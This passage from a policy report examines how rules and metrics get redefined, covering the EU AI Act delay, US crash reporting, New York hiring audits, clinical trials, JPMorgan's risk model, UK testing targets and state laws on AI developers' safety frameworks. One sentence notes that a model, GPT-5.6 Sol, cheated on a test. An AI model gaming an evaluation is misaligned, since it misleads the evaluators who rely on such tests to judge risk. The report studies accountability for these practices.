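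The legislators also narrowed the scope of some duties. They specified that AI which only assists users or improves performance does not fulfil a safety function, so fewer product components may count as high-risk. They moved machinery out of the Act's main system of duties, but required the Commission to write similar rules for it by August 2028. But they also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and gave existing image and text generators four months to start marking their output, instead of the six the Commission had proposed.

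A provider that first meets the high-risk duties on 2 December 2027 will be on time under the law, even though the original date was 16 months earlier. The Act's general application date remained August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. An official could therefore truthfully say that the Act had begun to apply on time, although the high-risk duties had not.

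### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) changed what companies must report about crashes. Since 2021, it has collected reports on vehicles with automated driving systems, which can drive themselves in at least some conditions, and on cars with "Level 2" driver assistance, which steer and control their speed while the driver stays alert. It uses the reports to look for safety defects. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, made four main changes:

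- Companies no longer report some minor crashes of automated vehicles. These are collisions with damage of $1,000 or less in which the automated vehicle was not the only vehicle involved and did not strike anything itself. A typical case would be a light bump from a car behind.
- A driver-assistance crash is no longer reportable just because someone had to tow a vehicle away. A tow still makes a crash reportable if an automated driving system was in use.
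- Only one company has to report each crash, unless another has materially different information. Previously, every company covered by the order had to report it, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).
- Companies have five days to report the more serious crashes. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the previous limit was one day.

Crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist must still be reported for both kinds of vehicle.

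NHTSA said the changes would "maintain the safety benefits of reporting while reducing unnecessary burdens". Its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, was more open about the economic aim. FleetOwner quotes him as wanting companies to "spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety", and calling the new policies a step towards making America more welcoming to the technology. In *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley finds that the order's basic structure survived, despite speculation that the agency would repeal it.

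There appears to be no published count of one fleet's crashes under both sets of rules, but a hypothetical fleet shows how the totals could change. Suppose it has 200 crashes a year, 50 of them light bumps that no longer count. For 30 of the other 150, both the manufacturer and the operator used to file a report. The old rules would produce 230 reports and the new ones 150, a fall of 35%, although the vehicles are no safer. If 15 of the crashes sent someone to hospital, the share of reported crashes with such an injury would rise from 7.5% to 10%. A company could therefore cite the lower total and a critic the higher injury share, although both result from the rule change.

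To avoid this error, an analyst can compare only the crashes that both versions cover, such as those with a hospital-treated injury, and divide their number by the distance the vehicles drove. Counting crashes instead of reports also helps, because NHTSA warns that several companies may have reported the same crash with different details. The agency archives the files from before the change and labels the later ones as following the new rules, so readers can at least see where the series breaks.

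NHTSA's order sets no limit on crashes, so a lower count cannot turn a missed target into a met one, and the amendment is not a redefinition in the sense used here. It could become part of one if a company or state had promised to keep reported crashes below a certain number. The nearest thing to a target in the order is the reporting deadline. NHTSA extended it but said it could still penalise companies for late or incomplete reports under the earlier versions. The AI developers' change logs described above contain no comparable statement about earlier misses.

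### Which hiring tools count in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 bans employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for racial and gender bias and the employer has told applicants about it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) summarises these duties. The employer must also publish the audit. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, but the department had to specify what "substantially assist" meant. In the final rule of April 2023, it limited the term to three cases:

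- the employer relies only on the tool's score or ranking;
- the score counts for more than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the score to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement.

The law applies if an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 40% and two interviews 30% each. If all three count equally, it does not apply unless the employer also lets the score overrule the interviews. Two companies can therefore use identical software on similar applicants, and only one will need an audit. An employer can also leave the law's scope by changing the weights on paper, and outsiders rarely see them.

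*Null Compliance* (2024) measured the result. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

The researchers warned against reading these figures as evidence of widespread violations, because an employer with no audit might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool didn't count. They called this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from employers of Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent the whole city. Some employers may also have sent notices only to people who applied.

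The published audits are also a poor guide to how biased the tools are. They report the ratio of each group's selection rate to the highest group's rate. American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, although Local Law 144 sets no limit. Only 9 of the 386 ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below this level, and some clients had paid for an audit but not published it. The city's rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which removed 20% of the ratios. This exclusion has a good statistical reason, since small samples give erratic results, but most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous groups.

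### One violation or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews. According to the summary of the audit in RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies.

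The comptroller's staff were rechecking the city's work and recorded cases of potential non-compliance, a lower standard than an established violation, so the gap does not mean that the city missed 16 proven offences. One company can also account for several cases, so the 17 cases may involve fewer than 17 companies. Employers decide how much weight a tool gets, so someone reading a company's website often can't tell whether the law applies. Confirming a violation would usually require the company's internal hiring records. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore, and DLA Piper's summary supports the view that some of it came from mistakes in the city's reviews.

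The comptroller's figures also cannot be compared with the students' results. The students counted documents at employers chosen largely because they hired graduates, while the comptroller looked for possible breaches at companies the city had already reviewed. A low rate of published audits and a high rate of potential violations could both be accurate.

### Effects on safety, duties and records

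A regulator's change can affect how safe people are, what companies must do, or only what appears in the records. The three cases differ most in the last two columns of this table.

| Change | What companies must do | What the records show | Evidence about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delay | Meet high-risk duties 12 or 16 months later, or not at all for some unchanged models | No breach in the meantime | No published estimate of the harm from waiting |
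| US crash reporting | Report fewer crashes, and serious ones more slowly | Fewer reports from the same crashes | No direct effect on driving; a possible loss of warnings |
| New York definition | Audit a tool only if its score dominates the decision | A missing audit proves nothing | Unknown whether discrimination rose or fell |

The American amendment comes closest to changing only the records, because a minor collision does the same damage whether or not anyone reports it. But it could affect safety later. If automated vehicles brake abruptly for no good reason, the cars behind will hit them, often at low speed, and NHTSA might detect the fault from a cluster of such reports. It will still receive reports of the collisions that cause more damage. Removing duplicate reports loses much less information, since companies must still supply anything materially different.

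The EU delay has the largest effect on duties, but its effect on safety depends on what companies would have done in August 2026. People lost at least 16 months of protection if companies would have built effective safeguards without waiting for standards, but they lost little if most companies would have produced hurried paperwork. The Commission could have examined both possibilities in an impact assessment.

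### What official records leave out about motive

Legal texts show what a public body changed and what reasons it gave, and consultation records show who asked for what, but they seldom show which argument decided the matter. The trade group CCIA Europe, for instance, asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the legislators adopted both. The Commission had already named those dates as the latest possible ones, so their adoption is not clear evidence that lobbying worked. The legislators refused other requests from industry. Telecommunications companies wanted the duties to start a full year after the standards were ready, and CCIA Europe wanted a longer period before existing systems had to mark their output. The legislators shortened that period instead.

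New York's record is similar. CIO Dive reports that the department revised its draft after a hearing in November 2022 and made further changes after comments at a second hearing in January 2023. The revisions could mean that officials wanted a workable definition or that they gave in to employers. The timing reflects better on the city than on the EU. The department settled the definition before enforcement began in July 2023, when nobody yet knew how many employers would comply, whereas EU legislators acted after the standards were late.

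The EU delay needed the agreement of an elected parliament and the member states' governments, so its approval was much more independent than an AI company's approval of changes to its own framework. That makes it harder for one interested party to control the result, but it also makes motive harder to identify, because hundreds of people voted for the same text, possibly for different reasons. Internal drafts and records of the options officials rejected would be better evidence of motive than the final text. They could show whether anyone seriously considered a shorter delay, or more staff and money to finish the standards on time.

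## What clinical trials, banking and official statistics show

Only a handful of cases come from AI developers, and nobody has run a controlled test of ways to stop a developer redefining a metric. Medicine, banking and government statistics have longer records of the same behaviour and some evidence that the AI field lacks, including counts of how often researchers change their measures and an official inquiry with access to a company's internal documents.

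### Outcome switching

A clinical trial usually measures several outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. Before it starts, the researchers should name a primary outcome, which is the main basis for judging the treatment, and list any secondary ones. They enter these in a public registry, which keeps dated copies. Outcome switching occurs when they later report different outcomes without saying so, which changes the measure used to judge the treatment. For example, researchers whose drug failed to prevent deaths might present it as a success because it lowered blood pressure.

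Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with a protocol written before the trial began or, if they could not find one, with the registry entry from that time. Checking each trial took one to seven hours.

The team judged the papers by CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that all five journals were listed as endorsing. CONSORT lets researchers change outcomes during a trial if they declare the change in the paper and explain it. The team therefore counted declared changes as correct reporting. Even by this standard, only nine trials had no discrepancies:

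- **Primary outcomes.** The researchers had named 97. Their papers reported 74 correctly (76%), presented four as secondary outcomes and left out 19.
- **Secondary outcomes.** The researchers had named 818, and their papers left out 367 (45%).
- **New outcomes.** The papers added 365 without declaring them, more than five per trial. They declared only about 14% of all their additions.

These figures show poor reporting, but not necessarily bias. The team did not judge why researchers had changed their outcomes or whether the changes affected a trial's conclusions, and a missing secondary outcome may matter little. More worryingly, 13 of the 67 trials left out at least one primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of earlier research. Eight of the studies it covered had examined the direction of the changes, and switching favoured statistically significant results in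 half the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate because they often could not see all the results.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies. The journals published 23:

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
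| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on primary outcomes but rejected every letter. It said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that any reader could compare a paper with the registry. Both the journal and *JAMA* said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, which is hard to accept because the papers reported so many unplanned ones.

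The editors of *Annals* argued more convincingly that outcomes chosen in advance "can be suboptimal or wrong". But this is a reason to change an outcome openly, which CONSORT already allows. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it had started, and said so in the paper.

### Heart trials before and after registration

COMPare measured how often researchers switch outcomes. To estimate how much the freedom to switch might affect their conclusions, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, without prior registration, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, after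 registration, only two (8%) did.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to present their best result as the primary one, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have looked successful, depending on whether the twelve include the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. This is close to the 57% for the earlier trials, and is the best evidence in the study that registration mattered.

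Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. All the trials published from 2000 onward were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around that time. Two other changes may have contributed. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show added benefit.

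Another possible explanation is that the earlier trials chose easier outcomes. Sorting the trials that Kaplan and Irvin list by type of primary outcome gives this comparison:

| Primary outcome | Benefit shown, published before 2000 | Benefit shown, published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events | 7 of 14 (50%) | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| Other measures, such as blood pressure or artery width | 10 of 16 (63%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

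The later trials used the harder outcomes more often, but the success rate fell sharply for those outcomes too, so the choice of outcome accounts for only a small part of the change.

The timing of registration is a more serious problem. Trials counted as registered if they were registered before publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000. Researchers in those trials probably registered their outcomes when the work was well under way, so registration could not have held them to their original plans. Low success rates are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 review of 120 such trials, found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33. Registration may have helped to remove false successes, but a fall of 49 percentage points is too large to credit to it alone.

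### JPMorgan's change of risk model

In 2012 the American bank JPMorgan Chase changed how it measured the risk of a portfolio that had gone over its limit. It was using value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day, based on past price movements. At the 95% confidence level, a VaR of $100 million means losses should exceed that amount on about one trading day in 20.

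A US Senate subcommittee reconstructed what happened from internal documents and published a bipartisan staff report in March 2013. In January 2012, the bank's Chief Investment Office was building a large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The position pushed VaR over both the office's limit and the bank's for four days in a row. Senior executives approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit. They had been told in the request that a new model would soon cut the office's VaR by 44%. The bank began using that model at the end of the month, and the office's reported VaR fell by about half. This ended the breach and let the traders take on more risk.

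The new model relied on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, and it contained formula errors. According to the bank's later review, one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. In April the bank reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million, without mentioning the new model. On 10 May it withdrew the model, returned to the old one and restated the average as $129 million. The trades eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

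The office had a respectable reason to want a new model, which it had been working on since 2011: it believed that the old one overstated its risks. The size of the loss does not prove this belief wrong, because VaR does not estimate how bad the worst days will be, and these losses built up over months. But the bank approved the model in a hurry while the office was over its limit, and executives had been told how far VaR would fall. The bank's own model reviewers missed the model's errors, so internal approval was a weak safeguard. If the bank had published VaR under both models in April, investors would have seen that one figure was nearly twice the other.

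### The UK's 100,000 tests a day

On 2 April 2020, the UK government announced a goal of 100,000 COVID-19 tests a day by the end of the month. On 1 May the Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, said the country had met it. His total included 40,369 test kits that the government had sent to people's homes or to places such as hospitals, and nobody knew how many of the kits had been used.

| Count for the last day of April | Number | Compared with the target |
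|---|---|---|
| Including kits sent out | 122,347 | 22% above |
| Excluding kits sent out | 81,978 | 18% below |

The lower figure may slightly understate the tests completed that day, because it could leave out kits sent out earlier and returned that day. But meeting the target would have required about 18,000 such returns. The government disclosed how many kits it had sent out, so anyone could calculate the lower figure.

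Ten days later David Norgrove, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, asked Hancock to clarify whether the target referred to testing capacity, tests administered, results received or people tested (Norgrove, 2020). He did not say whether the government had met the target. He accepted that measurements would need to change as the pandemic developed, and asked the government to show how it was defining, measuring and reporting its targets. Hancock (2020) replied that he strongly supported clear reporting and had authorised publication of "the most full and complete data".

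By then the government had a second target, which Norgrove's letter records as an ambition for 200,000 tests a day by the end of May. City A.M.'s *UK statistics watchdog hits out at government use of coronavirus testing data* reported that on 31 May Hancock announced the country had reached its target for daily testing *capacity*. Capacity is the number of tests a system could carry out, so the government could meet this target even if far fewer people took a test.

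Norgrove wrote again on 2 June, more sharply, that the government seemed to want the highest total possible, "even at the expense of understanding". According to Gulf Times' *ministers misleading public on virus tests*, he also objected that ministers mixed posted kits with completed tests at press conferences, and that there were no data on how many posted tests people completed. Hancock (2020) answered on 11 June that the government had set up the programme "at great speed" to meet an urgent need. That could explain gaps in the data, but it is a weaker defence of including posted kits in the headline total, because the government could count them separately.

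Norgrove's letters put an authoritative objection on the public record, but they came too late to affect the 1 May announcement. His first letter also did not prevent a similar ambiguity over the second target three weeks later.

### What carries over to AI metrics

The medical evidence suggests that publishing a target in advance does little unless someone later compares it with the result. COMPare checked trials published long after registration had become normal, in journals listed as endorsing a rule against undeclared changes, and most still had discrepancies. Like a trial registry, Anthropic's archive of old safety goals is useful because it lets outsiders recover the original wording. But outsiders can compare a registry entry with the paper a journal publishes, whereas AI developers often hold the only results and can decide not to publish them.

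CONSORT's requirement to declare and explain each change also transfers well to AI metrics. Medical researchers have measured deaths and heart attacks for decades, so they seldom have a good reason to redefine these outcomes halfway through a trial. AI developers set thresholds for abilities that no model yet has, and often learn what a test measures only after running a capable model on it, so they will need to correct their metrics more often. Several proposals for AI metrics borrow from trial registration because this requirement lets developers fix bad measures, many of which a ban on late changes would preserve.

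The statistics are harder to transfer to AI metrics. COMPare could estimate a rate of misreporting because it had 97 primary outcomes to check, most of them clearly defined. Anthropic's automated-research threshold has had only a few wordings and one declared crossing, and METR's researchers disagreed over whether the company had crossed it earlier. Two people checking a trial can usually agree on whether the paper reports deaths after one year, but a threshold worded as "meaningful" help leaves more room for dispute. Auditors of AI metrics could reliably record that a developer had changed its wording, but would often need judgement to decide whether the change had reversed a verdict.

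Mistakes are also easier to discover in banking than in AI development. JPMorgan's losses forced it to re-examine its model within about four months. A developer that wrongly places a dangerous model below a threshold may see no harm for years, either because its other safeguards work or because nobody tries to misuse the model. It would then have little reason to go back to the old measure. Outsiders would learn of the mistake only if the developer had published results under both measures or had let someone else run the old test.

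## Laws and codes that govern changes to a safety framework

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to disclose changes to their safety frameworks and give reasons, much as CONSORT does for clinical trials. None of them requires a developer to get permission before weakening its framework, and only Illinois will require an independent audit.

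### What a developer must do when it changes its framework

SB 53's rules on frameworks apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework and comply with it. A company that makes a "material modification" has 30 days to "clearly and conspicuously publish" the new text "and a justification for that modification", according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

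The law does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so the developer is the first to judge whether a change needs a justification. The law also sets no minimum length or level of detail for the justification, so a single clause, like the one Anthropic gave for rewriting its novel-weapons threshold, might be enough.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 30-day rule in almost the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York amended its act to match California's after Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original lacked "adequate specificity". But New York gives its regulator more power. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks.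 The office must also approve any change in how often a company reports on the risks of using its models internally, whereas a company in California can make that change alone.

Illinois passed its law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe its annual audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the 30-day rule and, from January 2028, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks, and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. The developer then has 30 days to publish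 a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer to write a changelog for "any update" to its safety framework, "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". The developer must also give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, unredacted access to the new version within five business days of confirming it.

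Two other provisions of the code would help an investigator judge a change. At least once a year, the developer must assess its framework and record "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". The framework must also estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. If a company loosened a rule shortly before the date it had forecast, the AI Office would have written evidence that the company had anticipated the problem.

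| Instrument | Notice of a change | Reasons | Outside check | Bar on weakening | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Public, within 30 days, if material | Required | None required | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Public, within 30 days, if material | Required | None required, but the state office can add reporting duties | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
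| SB 315 (Illinois) | Public, within 30 days, if material | Required | Annual independent audit | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU code of practice | To the AI Office, within five business days, for any update | Required | AI Office can read the full text; no approval needed | Indirect | None for breaking the code itself; the Commission enforces the AI Act |

The EU code indirectly restricts the weakening of a framework by requiring that it stay "at least state-of-the-art". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, quotes a definition of this term as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A company that weakened its rules while its competitors kept theirs would struggle to meet that standard. The requirement would give less protection if the leading companies all weakened their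 rules together, because a regulator would have fewer examples of stricter practice to compare them with.

### Penalties and enforcement

Lawmakers in California and New York reduced the maximum penalties before their laws took effect. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A California State Assembly analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that would also have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no such requirement.

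Gallagher considers $1 million too small a penalty to deter companies of this size. In early 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. The penalty itself is therefore trivial, but an official finding that a company had broken its own safety rules could do more damage by hurting its reputation.

Only a state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. Of the three state laws, only SB 53 had rules on frameworks in effect by late November 2026. The New York rules begin in January 2027 and the Illinois rules a year later. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was an early test of SB 53, but no ruling or penalty appears to have become public.

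The EU code is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still object to a framework that a developer had updated by the correct procedure.

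### A security standard narrowed eight days before a release

A hypothetical case shows what these rules would achieve in practice. Suppose a developer that is subject to all four decides on Tuesday 5 September 2028 that its security standard will no longer cover most insiders, much as Anthropic did before it released Claude Opus 4. It releases a new model on Wednesday 13 September. The rules set these deadlines:

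- **12 September.** The AI Office must have access to the new framework and the changelog.
- **13 September.** The company must publish a transparency report with the model, as all three states require. The report has to summarise the company's risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, but it does not have to mention that the security standard has changed.
- **5 October.** The company must publish the new framework and its justification, 22 days after the release.
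- **June 2029.** If the company's auditor reports each June, this is when the first independent assessment of the change would be ready.

None of these rules would stop or delay the release. The AI Office would have as little as one day to read the change, and the public might not learn of it until three weeks after the model came out. The state laws would therefore not have addressed Greenblatt's objection that outsiders had too little time to criticise Anthropic's change.

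The EU code sets an earlier deadline for a developer's original framework, which the developer must confirm at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. This deadline appears in the measure on creating a framework, but not in the one on updating it. If it also applied to updates, the change on 5 September would have come six days too late for this model. The developer also describes in its own framework how it decides that an update is confirmed, which gives it some control over when the five business days begin.

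A company that used the full 30 days in the United States would take a legal risk. The state laws require it to comply with its framework, but on 13 September its website would still show the old version, and the laws do not specify which version applies between the decision and the publication. A cautious company would therefore publish the new text before the release, so the rule may lead to earlier disclosure than it requires.

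The company would also have difficulty arguing that the change was only a clarification and therefore not material, because all three state laws require a framework to cover the protection of unreleased model weights from "internal or external parties". But the laws may require only that a company describe its approach to internal parties, and a company that openly excludes most of its engineers from the standard has done that. The EU code may require more. METR's template, which is based mainly on the code, lists measures against insider threats among its security protections, so the AI Office might question the exclusion itself as well as how the company announced it.

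The laws are more useful if the company was already breaking the old standard. Each state can penalise a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and none of the three laws makes a later change retroactive. If the company had failed to protect its weights from insiders in August, narrowing the standard in September would not make that failure lawful. The Illinois auditor would have to report a material failure as a deviation, and the company would have to record the failure in its next assessment under the EU code. An auditor with access to Anthropic's security records could have determined whether the breach Greenblatt suspected had occurred.

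Employees may be the best source of evidence about why a company made a change. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law and report it to the attorney general. The New York act has no equivalent section. Weakening a standard is legal if the company discloses it properly, so an employee who knew that managers had weakened one to meet a release date would be protected only if the change also created a specific and substantial danger, or if the published justification was misleading enough to break the law.

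### Anthropic's two frameworks

All these duties apply to the framework a developer adopts to comply with the law, which may not be its best-known safety policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher reports that the company designed it for the new law instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. She describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with defined tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The Midas Project therefore considers Anthropic legally bound only by the vague compliance framework, and not by the detailed Responsible Scaling Policy.

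If that is correct, the 30-day rule would not cover many of the changes examined in earlier sections. For example, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment after SB 53 took effect, but it did so in its voluntary policy. Anthropic chose to explain that change, but under this arrangement California would not require it to explain the next change to that policy.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the legal framework. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework but sets few minimum requirements for what the framework promises. A company that puts an ambitious or experimental goal in its legal framework risks a penalty that a less ambitious competitor avoids. Keeping such goals in a voluntary policy lets a company aim higher than the law requires and correct its mistakes quickly. This would be a reasonable response to a badly designed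 incentive, but the promises most worth enforcing would tend to stay out of the legal framework.

The separation may be less complete than the Midas Project suggests. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that definition too, whichever document Anthropic designates for compliance. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they concern the legal framework. Anthropic could therefore break the law by falsely claiming to follow its voluntary policy, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

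The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Because OpenAI also has a separate Frontier Governance Framework, anyone making a similar complaint about a later model might first have to establish that the Preparedness Framework is still legally binding.

### The limits of an audit

An audit against a document the company wrote has the same weakness. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework because the company designed the framework to be easy to satisfy.

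Suppose one developer promises that no more than 20 named employees will have access to its model weights, and another promises "access controls appropriate to the risk". Each gives access to 25 people. The auditor has to report a deviation at the first company but could reasonably pass the second, although their security is identical. The first company can solve its problem by adopting the second company's wording, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Audits of this kind can therefore encourage companies to write vaguer promises.

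The Illinois law still goes further than the other state laws by requiring an auditor to check compliance with the 30-day rule. The auditor can therefore disagree with a company that treated an important change as immaterial. In a dispute like those over the four releases described earlier, an auditor could at least publish a different reading of the policy, though probably after the release. The auditor also has to assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority.

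Developers keep some control over the audit. They can make the auditor work on their premises and restrict note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets or security. The state receives only a copy of the report, redacted on the same grounds permitted for other published documents. These limits are understandable when an audit covers how a model could be stolen, but they make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's conclusions.

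### Who should write the standard

The policy writer Dean Ball has argued against having legislators write the rules, which is the obvious alternative if companies write ones that are easy to pass. According to Gallagher, Ball considers it arguably a strength of SB 53 that it does not prescribe technical rules, because AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to identify the best ones. The history of the frameworks partly supports his view. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's original three-month testing schedule into law, the company would have had to follow it until the legislature amended the law, even after concluding that the schedule made tests less thorough.

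Gallagher agrees that policymakers should probably not write the technical standards, but she does not think companies should write them either. She cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard their scaling policies once these became inconvenient. They argued that even a company that starts out committed to safety needs investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not tolerate safety promises that reduce their returns.

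She points to financial accounting as an alternative. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a non-profit with technical expertise, writes the accounting rules, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A company that dislikes its results cannot rewrite the rules it reports under. An equivalent body for AI could decide, for instance, how every developer should score a model that cheats on a test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. However, evaluators do not yet agree on many such questions, and adopting a common standard too early could force every company to use the same bad measure.

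The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a system they call regulatory markets. The government would decide what outcomes regulation should achieve, and private bodies that it licenses and oversees would compete to develop the technical methods for achieving them. This would allow the methods to change faster than legislation without letting developers make the changes.

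Competition between regulators could reintroduce the problem, however. If a developer could choose its regulator, it might fail one regulator's test and switch to another whose test it expected to pass. This would have the same effect as choosing among test methods after seeing the results. The government could restrict such moves or withdraw the licences of lenient regulators. But it would need to observe outcomes to recognise leniency, and until a catastrophe happens there is little evidence of which regulator is too lenient.

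SB 53 is a small step towards outside standards. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers, and must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a definition applies. The law does not require the same consideration for the capability thresholds in the frameworks, where the report's cases suggest outside verification is most needed.

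Federal policy may make the existing rules temporary. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification in their place. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress followed the recommendation, American developers' legal duty to explain changes to their frameworks could end before the first Illinois audit.

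## Measurement practices that detect or prevent redefinition

None of the laws described above would stop a company from weakening a rule just before a release. Other practices could prevent such a change or make it easier to notice, and developers could adopt most of them without legislation. Some apply before anyone knows the result, some when the company changes the rule, and others only afterwards.

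### Registering the metric in advance

To register a metric, a developer writes down what it will measure, how, and which results will lead to which verdict. The developer then files a dated copy that it cannot later alter, so that readers can compare the copy with the published result. Registration can protect all six elements of a metric, but it is most useful for the method and the decision rule, which safety frameworks often leave unspecified.

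*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion about a model and whether they registered that rule beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. In the standard's invented example, a company tells the British and American government testing bodies that it will raise a model's risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. If exactly three held, the company could not then start requiring four without those bodies noticing.

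Two proposals would extend registration to other parts of a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the harm categories, the sampling plan, the failure rates the tests should be able to detect and the decision criteria before any decision to deploy. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting format, has a field for whether evaluators published their design, including their rules for excluding tasks, before they built the test.

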